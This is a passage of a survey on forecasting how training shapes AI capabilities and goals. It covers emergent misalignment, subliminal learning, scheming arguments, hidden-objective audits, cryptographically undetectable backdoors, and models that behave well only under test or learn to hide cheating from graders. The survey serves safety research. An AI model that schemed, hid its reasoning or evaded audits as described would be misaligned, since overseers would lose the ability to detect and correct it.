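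They describe a model by its pre-training loss L, and approximate its accuracy on a task by

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the level of guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They fine-tuned many checkpoints with different amounts of data, D, and fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

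Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. When they used all the smaller model's checkpoints, the forecasts for all four tasks were within 0.1 of the correct loss. They then removed the more capable checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could forecast.

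| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the largest needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These come close to full forecasts, since the method uses only models that lack a named ability to predict the point at which it will appear. (Three of the checkpoints were already past that point on GSM8K, but still scored below 3%.) However, the true answers were already available, so the test was retrospective. One GSM8K forecast also failed, although another made from weaker models succeeded.

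A fourfold lead is small compared with that of loss forecasts. If an ability appeared only at the end of the 12-million-dollar run described earlier, forecasting it would first require about 3 million dollars of training. Some of this need not be an extra cost, because models of different sizes behaved similarly at the same loss, so early checkpoints of the main run might serve as the weaker models. The warning would then come a quarter of the way through the run. Snell and colleagues contrast their lead with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for an ability that smaller models already had.

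They also made a forecast for larger models. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. After fine-tuning these models, the researchers estimated that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which corresponds to around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to check this against. Later models that can program neither confirm nor refute the forecast, because their developers used different training data.

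If reducing the loss by 0.15 takes a model more than four times as large, an error of 0.1 in loss, which Snell and colleagues still count as a success, could correspond to a factor of two or three in model size. That factor is about as large as the lead on two of their four tasks, although many of their errors were well below 0.1.

Nobody knows whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of an ability or brings out one the model already has. The method may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. The random seed could matter too, since Zhao and colleagues found model sizes at which some runs acquired an ability and others didn't. The OpenLLaMA series doesn't show how much the point at which an ability appears varies between runs. The forecaster also has to choose the task and supply examples of it, so the method can't reveal an ability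 that nobody has thought to test.

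## Attempts to forecast the behaviour and goals that training instils

Harmful behaviour is harder to forecast than a named ability because it may appear in situations the developer never considered. The best-known example is emergent misalignment.

### A behaviour found by accident

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models to write insecure code. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming, such as a user mentioning being bored. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered this by accident.

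The original test has eight open-ended questions. A second language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. One common rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count.

The rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning depends heavily on the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data, all on questions outside the training domain. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) cites a rate of only 4.01% for a model trained on misaligned code, and found 5.88% after training on harmless aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. These experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it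 suggests that screening out malicious examples wouldn't be enough to prevent misalignment.

A forecast of the rate would also not be enough to predict how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with equal rates on the eight questions and finds that they misbehave in different ways.

### What researchers can now predict about it

Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that misalignment usually grows as the training loss falls, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss.

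Li and colleagues tried to predict which questions would get the worst answers. They used activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. For each question, they recorded the original model's activations and calculated

distance = 1 − cos(question's activations, average activations of the training prompts)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and scored the answers to 822 questions. The models gave worse answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

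The figure of −0.73 overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation. They also reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. More fundamentally, the distance uses only the training prompts, so two datasets with the same prompts would give identical distances even if one had good answers and the other harmful ones. The method therefore predicts where misalignment will appear if the data cause any, but not whether they will.

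*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also used activations from before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. But the researchers fitted their formula to scores from models that had already been fine-tuned, so it could predict scores for untested questions only after the training had been done.

Small features of the data can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the apparent improvement. A forecast based only on a summary such as "bad medical advice" would miss both effects.

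### Persona vectors

One way to take account of such features is to measure how the model itself represents the data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for "evil", researchers give the model evil and kind instructions and subtract the average activations:

v = average activations with evil instructions − average activations with kind instructions

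*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can use a description of a trait in ordinary language to automatically find a direction, v, in a model's activations that corresponds to the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and proposed it for screening data, among other uses. Before fine-tuning, a developer runs the training examples through the model and measures how far their activations point along v. A high average is a sign that training may strengthen the trait.

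A forward pass through a network takes a third as much computation as training on the same text, so screening a whole dataset once takes about a ninth as much as fine-tuning on it for three epochs. A developer could reduce this further by screening only a sample.

The developer must choose the trait in advance, and one direction may not suit every dataset. Li and colleagues tested a related claim, that models trained on different harmful datasets become misaligned along nearly the same direction. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

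Persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, seem to form early in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that they still changed the finished model's behaviour in the expected way. A developer might therefore be able to measure them long before pre-training ends.

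### Traits that the data don't show

Subliminal learning is harder to predict because people can't see the trait in the training data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes came to favour cats too.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when teacher and student share the same starting weights. In a simple version, the teacher's weights change by a small amount d, in a gradient step that strengthens some trait. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × d, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that learns to copy this output by gradient descent on squared error changes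 its own weights by η × Jᵀ × J × d, where η is its learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

d · (η × Jᵀ × J × d) = η × ‖J × d‖²

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't go against the teacher's change. Because d points downhill on the loss for the trait, the student's small step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same.

For example, suppose a model's fondness for cats is w₁ + w₂ and its output for numbers is w₁ − 0.5 × w₂. Raising both of the teacher's weights by 0.1 raises its number output by 0.05. Training a student to copy that output, with a learning rate of 1, raises the student's w₁ by 0.05 and lowers its w₂ by 0.025. The student's fondness for cats therefore rises by 0.025, although no training example mentioned cats.

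If the student has different starting weights, the numbers it outputs may depend on its weights differently. The overlap is then no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

This forecast takes almost no computation, but it covers a single small step and gives only the direction of the change. Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and several other models. For open models, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect.

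Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast such hidden effects. They report that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot them by reading the data. Their method averages the model's activations over the training examples, without training the model on them. It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, and counts how often a given trait appears. They tested the method on datasets designed to instil a preference for one animal, leader or place.

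| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

These results are for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The forecast had the right direction in three cases, but was far too low for Reagan and completely wrong for New York. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. A forecaster would have to choose the strength without knowing the answer.

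The method took between 10% and 27% as much GPU time as fine-tuning. In another test, on code, training on secure code surprisingly raised the rate of unsafe answers more than training on insecure code did. The rate rose from 40.75% to 47.85% after training on secure code and to 45.40% after training on insecure code. The forecasts were 45.05% for secure code and 44.85% for insecure code.

### Calculating the effect of each example

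Data attribution takes a more exact approach. It predicts how a trained network's output would change if particular examples had been missing from its training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1. Setting it to 0 removes the example. Let f be a measurement on the trained network, such as its loss on one test question. They approximate f near the original data by

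f(w₁, …, wₙ) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + g₁ × (w₁ − 1) + … + gₙ × (wₙ − 1)

where gᵢ is the influence of example i. If the loss is 2.000 and three examples have influences of 0.003, −0.001 and 0.002, removing all three should lower it to 1.996.

Finding how training examples influence the final loss requires a complete training run. An example used at step 500 slightly changes the weights, which changes the gradient at step 501 and at every later step. Its influence is its immediate effect multiplied by the responses of all the steps that follow. Ilyas and Engstrom calculate this by training the network, then working backwards from the last step to the first. Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training.

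After that, each prediction takes almost no compute, because it only requires adding up influences. A developer could compare 1,000 slightly different versions of a dataset on one measurement using the compute of about five training runs instead of 1,000. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops the approach for many measurements at once. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had already used the same kind of gradient to choose training data for models of up to 2 billion parameters and to design data that damage a model.

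The predictions are accurate for small changes. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods reached only 0.25 on the classifier. Accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20%, because the straight-line approximation gets worse further from the original data.

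This success is compatible with the experiments in which one changed bit altered a tenth of a network's predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the seed and data order fixed, and they require training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights have nearly proportional effects. They say that many standard training procedures aren't smooth. To work around this, they train for a few hundred steps first and analyse only what follows, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity drops sharply early in training.

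In principle, the measurement could be the probability that the warehouse cart turns towards a yellow forklift. The developer could then predict how removing a few examples would change that probability. The approximation may fail for much larger changes, such as replacing the whole dataset, as when someone fine-tunes a model on insecure code.

### Testing forecasters on fine-tuning runs

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is the most direct test so far. Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. They determined the answers by fine-tuning the models and testing them on multiple-choice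 items with one misaligned option each.

Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models, given the question and 100 training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448.

Chen and colleagues did better with a method that combines four numbers:

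- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how consistently the data push a model towards this failure;
- how strongly the data push towards any failure at all;
- how often the model already failed before fine-tuning.

A language model with search tools reads 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples to supply the second and third numbers. A simple statistical formula then converts all four numbers into a probability. The method scored 0.801 on datasets not used to fit the formula, and on five models more capable than any used to fit it. The formula relied mainly on the third number, which supports the view that such data affect a model's behaviour broadly.

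The probabilities themselves improved less than one would expect from the AUROC. Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure increased, 0 if it didn't). Their method scored 0.134, where lower is better. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.172.

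Each forecast takes little computation, but fitting the formula requires earlier fine-tuning runs. Accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 questions, which require at least 63 runs because each run provides answers to at most 16. A developer can then reuse the formula.

The method also works only for known kinds of failure, and it predicts multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used its warnings to remove training examples, models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether they also did better in open conversations. They haven't tested the method on reinforcement learning, pre-training or larger datasets.

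*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted task scores for more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs from features of the data and a short trial run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the strongest language models matched training settings to completed curves with 82% to 86% accuracy. Accuracy was near chance when the researchers matched settings using the models' own forecasts of the curves, so the models were evidently much better at recognising the effects of a setting than at predicting them.

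### Forecasting from rewards

When people or programs score a model's answers, there is also a theoretical forecast. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard formula for the best possible result of training that maximises a reward while penalising distance from the original model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives flattering answers 10% of the time, flattery earns one extra point of reward, and β is 0.5. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the model should end up flattering 45% of the time.

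One can forecast the behaviour that training will instil by sampling answers from the original model and scoring them, without any training. But real training may stop short of the optimum or miss it. Sampling also fails for rare behaviour. If the original model schemes in one answer in ten million, a forecaster would probably need tens of millions of samples to see any scheming, although a large enough reward could still make scheming common.

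Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to reason about which concepts a preference dataset rewards. They compare the preferred and rejected answers using features from a sparse autoencoder, and treat any concept that differs significantly between the two as something the model might learn. With this method they found that training on Dolci, a popular open preference dataset, made a model easier to manipulate into ignoring its safeguards.

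### Changing what a model reads in pre-training

All the tests on language models so far started from an already trained model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model more likely to behave badly itself. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the data differed only in their discussion of AI. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas and counted how often they chose the misaligned of two actions.

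| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, dilemmas covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The hypothesis correctly predicted the direction of most effects, but it couldn't have predicted their size. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect on the other dilemmas. The error bars cover variation across eight prompt wordings, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated with different seeds.

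Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training, which reversed one of the differences. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI still did much better than the ordinary one, at 9% against 34%. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one, so a forecast based on the pre-training results would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

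Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $40,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. By the usual rule, each used about 1/280 as many operations as the 70-billion-parameter run, so this is a plausible size for a pilot. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit, so a developer with an existing model could test new documents for less. Nobody has yet shown that the results carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model.

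*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory that would explain the results. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. The paper therefore recommends putting good AI characters in the training data. Li and colleagues object to explaining emergent misalignment this way. They found that models fine-tuned on harmful datasets gave worse answers to questions close to those datasets than to distant ones, but that a model instructed to play an evil character did not. The theory may still be right about pre-training even if it doesn't explain every effect of fine-tuning.

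### Forecasting goals by counting

Some writers use counting arguments to try to forecast an AI's goals without any measurements. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, these writers start from the claim that there are many more possible outcomes of one kind than of another, and conclude that the first kind is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect the second.

Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument in a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, but far fewer goals would make it behave well for good reasons. If training picks more or less at random among the goals that lead to good performance, it will probably produce a schemer.

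Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks would fail on new data. In Mingard and colleagues' digit experiment, trained networks classified test images as odd or even with an error rate below 2%. If every way of labelling those images were equally likely, the error rate would have been about 50%.

Belrose and Pope also object to treating all possible goals as equally likely, because the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For instance, "follows yellow objects" could count as one goal, or as a thousand if one lists each kind of yellow object separately. They also doubt that an AI has goals separate from its behaviour.

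The strict counting argument for scheming assumes that all the models training could produce are equally likely, and even some people who worry about scheming accept that it is weak. In a looser form, without that assumption, the conclusion is only that schemers are numerous enough among those models to deserve attention. Others answer that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that work, and that nobody has put similar effort into preventing scheming.

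The reply removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to expect good goals. A network that does well on ordinary test inputs could still have learned the wrong goal, like the cart that follows yellow forklifts. A forecaster needs the probability of each goal under actual training, which counting can't provide.

### Forecasting motivations from what training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a more informative argument called the behavioural selection model. They expect an AI to end up with motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to keep those motivations. Several kinds of motivation fit this description. An AI might want reward for its own sake, want power later and see good behaviour as a way to get it, or have a mixture of habits that happen to score well.

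Selection during training can rule out motivations that earn even slightly less reward, but the choice among those that earn equal reward depends on their starting odds, or prior. Suppose one motivation starts with four times as much influence as another. If the first earns slightly less reward and so loses 1% of its relative influence in each of 500 rounds, the odds end at about 38 to 1 in favour of the second. If the two lead to identical behaviour throughout training, the odds remain 4 to 1 in favour of the first.

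The later post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards. It describes the model as quite predictive in the short to medium term, but acknowledges that the model omits how an AI's motivations may change when it reflects on them. In the discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant suggests that further work on the prior would be more fruitful and calls for more empirical research.

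Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is a small test of this kind of reasoning. Counting brackets and checking their nesting scored equally well, so selecting for correct answers could not favour either rule. Adding examples still changed how often models learned each rule. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know how easily gradient descent finds each one.

### Cost and accuracy compared

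| Method | What it forecasts | Cost | Accuracy | Starts from a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to training prompts (Li and colleagues) | Which questions get the worst answers | One pass over the prompts and questions | Average correlation −0.73, for grouped questions | Yes |
| Persona vectors | Change in a chosen trait | About a ninth of a three-pass fine-tuning, or less | A direction may not suit every dataset | Yes |
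| Added average activations (Wang and colleagues) | Rate of a chosen trait | 10% to 27% of fine-tuning | Right direction in 3 of 4 cases above | Yes |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Effect of removing examples | 3 to 5 training runs per measurement | Correlation 0.96 to 0.97 for 1% removed | Needs a full run of its own |
| Subliminal-learning theorem | Direction of one small step | Almost none | Proven under its conditions | Not necessarily, but student and teacher must share starting weights |
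| Four-number forecast (Chen and colleagues) | Whether a known failure increases | Reading 100 to 200 examples, after many earlier runs | AUROC 0.801 | Yes |
| Smaller pre-training run (Tice and colleagues) | Effect of pre-training data on alignment | About 20,000 GPU hours | Untested as a forecast for larger models | No |
| Counting arguments | Whether scheming is likely | Almost none | The same reasoning fails for ordinary generalisation | No |
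| Behavioural selection model | Which motivations could survive training | Almost none | No numerical test | No |

Forecasting saves very little money on small fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to like pandas took 42 minutes on one GPU, which would cost about $1.40 at the assumed rental price, while the forecast would cost about 25 cents. A developer could just train the model and test it. Such forecasts are more useful to someone who has to screen thousands of datasets, or who doesn't want to create a dangerous model even briefly.

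Forecasting the results of pre-training would save more, because pre-training accounts for most of the $12 million bill. But at that stage the developer has no trained model whose activations it could measure, so it has to rely on small runs or on arguments about what training tends to produce.

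## Whether alignment needs forecasts before training or inspection during and after it

A developer that can't forecast a planned model's goals could train the model anyway, examine it, and then discard or correct it. This plan works only if the examination reliably finds bad goals and the model does no serious harm before then. People who want forecasts doubt that one or both of these conditions will hold.

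### Why choosing data may require a theory

Developers align language models mostly by choosing what the models learn from, such as by fine-tuning them on examples of good answers or rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that all such methods are indirect. The data shape the loss, the loss guides training, training builds internal structure, and that structure determines what the model does with new inputs. Someone who doesn't understand these links could choose sensible data and still get a bad model.

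Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that perfect data might not be enough for alignment. Even if the aligned solution has the lowest loss, Watanabe's formula can favour a simpler one when there are too few examples. They expect this to be common, because human values have many edge cases and a rule that ignores them is simpler.

In an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, transformers learning a regression task first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one. The simple solution generalised, while the complex one memorised the training tasks. So a preference for simplicity can also help when the simple solution is the desired one.

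One objection is that trial and error has worked well so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of steam engines, which tinkerers built without much theory. When engineers pushed the engines to higher pressures, boilers exploded, and making them safe took a better understanding of heat. But engineers also made boilers safer with pressure tests and regular inspections, so the example is less one-sided than the paper suggests. Another objection is that the necessary understanding may be unattainable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this is quite plausible, but note that interpretability tools have already found a lot of structure in large models.

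The argument shows that developers need to know how data affect goals, but not that they need a forecast for each run. Wang and Murfet could make more networks learn the right bracket rule without being able to predict which ones would, and that kind of knowledge might be enough for a developer choosing between datasets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also want better tools for reading the structure of trained models, which is a form of inspection.

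### Giving a reason in advance

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2021 that anyone planning to train an advanced AI should first write a "training story" with two main parts. The training goal describes the model the developer hopes to get, including roughly how it should work internally and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why training should produce that model rather than another that scores equally well.

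For the warehouse cart, the goal might be a network that recognises loading doors and steers towards them. Rewarding the cart for reaching the door isn't a sufficient rationale, because a cart that follows yellow objects could earn the same reward. The rationale also needs something that favours the door-recognising cart, such as painting the doors in many colours. A story whose only rationale is "we will reward good behaviour" leaves this out.

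A training story is a forecast that takes almost no compute. It gives no probabilities, and a plausible story can be false. Tice and colleagues could have written a reasonable one predicting that text about misaligned AI would leave a model less aligned after fine-tuning, but they found the opposite. Training stories are probably most useful for finding plans that have no rationale. They can also include inspection. One plan analysed this way calls for checking the model at intervals and dropping versions that fail, so the plan's rationale depends on how good the checks are.

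Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that people need a science of artificial minds before they can safely build minds smarter than their own. Without one, he thinks, regulators won't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He also points out that an AI's first chance to seize power will differ from every test. The tests may therefore reveal little about what it would do, just as making someone mock dictator of a town reveals little about what he would do with a real army.

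Critics answered that a science can be messy and still useful, as chemistry is. They also doubted that people need to understand how a system works in detail to be confident about its general behaviour. The Wright brothers, for instance, got their wing designs by testing more than 200 shapes in a wind tunnel.

Soares's point about the first real test is the strongest part of his case, but it counts against forecasts as well as inspections. Both an inspector and a forecaster who learns from small models have to assume that the patterns they find will continue in a situation nobody has tried, but the inspector can study the actual model.

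### Examining a finished model

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested inspection in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. The model exploited errors in reward models, the automatic scorers developers use in training. The researchers had trained it on invented documents describing these errors, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also exploited some errors that its later training had never rewarded.

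The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models. But the training data contained documents that described the errors, and a goal that arises by accident might not be described in the training data. Three successes are also too few to show how often audits fail. If each audit missed a bad goal 63% of the time, all three teams would still succeed 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% would take 29 successes in a row, ideally on 29 different flaws.

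More models with known flaws would help measure the miss rate. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger describes building such models at Anthropic, partly to test whether the company's safeguards work. The measured rate applies to flaws that researchers thought to plant, and inspection might miss other flaws more often.

Ordinary use can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests hadn't captured. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI found the problems before a public release, but only after people had begun using the model for real work.

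### Flaws that no efficient search can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone can plant a flaw, or backdoor, that no efficient test will find. Their first method uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key produce a valid code for any message. Anyone can check the code with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

The attacker adds a small circuit to the network that reads fine details of the input, such as the last digit of each pixel's brightness, as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can use the secret key to get that output from almost any input by changing the input very slightly. A tester who only runs the network would have to forge a signature to find such an input. At the usual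 level of security, guessing one would take around 10³⁸ attempts.

Someone reading the weights might notice the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second method for simpler learners, whose hidden weights are drawn at random and never trained. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution. Even someone with all the weights and training data could not tell the two distributions apart without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

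These proofs depend on an attacker with a secret, much as Chatziafratis and colleagues' proof depends on someone who designs every example. Ordinary gradient descent involves no secret key, and nobody has shown that it produces flaws of this kind. The proofs are most relevant to a developer who uses someone else's weights or code, or whose own system has been tampered with.

A weaker version of the problem might arise by itself, however. A model could learn to behave badly only when it has strong evidence that it is no longer being tested, such as control of real money or months of consistent news. Testers can't easily fake such evidence, so they might never produce the input that triggers the bad behavior, even though no mathematical barrier would prevent it.

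In the preprint *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues more generally that no check can always be right, cover every possible input, and finish in polynomial time, although any two of these are possible together. For example, one can certify a model for a limited range of inputs. One of the arguments assumes that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in how aligned they are. This is hard to accept if nobody will train the networks further, since they would never act differently. Agarwal allows that bounded or probabilistic assurance remains possible, which is all that most inspectors hope for.

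### Models that pass without being good

An audit also fails if the model recognises it and behaves well for that reason, as a scheming AI would. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of 25% for the probability that a goal-directed AI would scheme if it were capable of scheming and trained by standard methods.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting a level above which work must stop. Such cases would be harder to count if a model didn't mention the test in its written reasoning.

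The chance of deploying a bad model also depends on what the developer does after a failed audit. Suppose 30 of every 100 runs produce a bad goal, and the audit catches 24 of them and fails no good models. If the developer discards every model that fails, 76 remain, of which 6 are bad, or 7.9%. Repeating this with fresh seeds doesn't change the expected percentage, because each new model is an independent draw.

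Correcting the failed models instead can make things worse. Suppose the developer trains all 24 further until they pass, and this gives half of them a good goal but only teaches the other half to hide a bad one. All 100 models now pass, but 18 of them are bad, and a developer who looked only at the final results would think the correction had worked. OpenAI recommends for the same reason that automatic graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down.

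To avoid this, a developer could keep some tests out of training and use them only to decide whether to discard a model, but that is expensive when each discarded model cost $12 million.

### Examining checkpoints during training

A developer can examine saved checkpoints while training is under way, so forecasting the run and waiting for it to end aren't the only options. If a bad goal is visible a fifth of the way through, stopping there saves 80% of the cost, or $9.6 million for the 70-billion-parameter run.

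The tests need little compute. Running that model on a million test conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/45,000 of the training compute. That would cost less than $300 at the assumed rental price, and repeating it at 20 checkpoints would cost about $5,000. Paying researchers to read the results and investigate anything strange would cost far more.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a good model has a 1% chance of failing each check, and the errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20 checks. A model can also change a lot in the roughly 47,000 training steps between checks.

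Inspecting a model partway through training is informative about the finished model only if its goal has already formed and will last. Some evidence is encouraging. Persona vectors appear early in pre-training, and the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues studied settled into a stable basin of the loss well before training ended. But a model's goal could still change within a stable basin, and later reinforcement learning may create goals that no pre-training checkpoint contains.

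According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, incidents during training runs in 2026 showed that a developer who inspects only the finished model may catch problems too late, and this danger grows as models become more capable. Testing checkpoints reduces the delay, but a developer also needs containment and live monitoring for what the model does between tests.

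### Explanations built alongside training

The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group in California, hopes to make inspection less dependent on finding the right test. A second process would update an explanation of the network's behaviour as gradient descent changes the network. The group wants this to take about as much compute as the training, which would double the total cost of the example run to about $24 million. The explanation might reveal a dangerous behaviour that no tester had triggered, though it wouldn't be a cheap forecast.

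The advantage of knowing a model's internal conditions is clearest for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when ten internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in ten. If the conditions are independent, the answer appears once in ten billion inputs. A tester sampling inputs at random would need tens of billions to see it. Someone who knew about the ten conditions could estimate the probability of each from a thousand samples and multiply the results.

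The weakness is that the estimate assumes the conditions are independent. If they usually occur together, the true rate could be close to one in ten. The group assumes that quantities are independent until the explanation includes a reason why they aren't, so its estimates depend on noticing the important reasons.

In 2025 the group adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same compute. Anyone can measure progress by comparing the two. In 2026 it published a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 had failed. Both are far smaller than a language model with 70 billion parameters. A useful estimate might not require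 full understanding, but the group hasn't yet shown that its methods work on large trained models.

### Safety cases before and during a run

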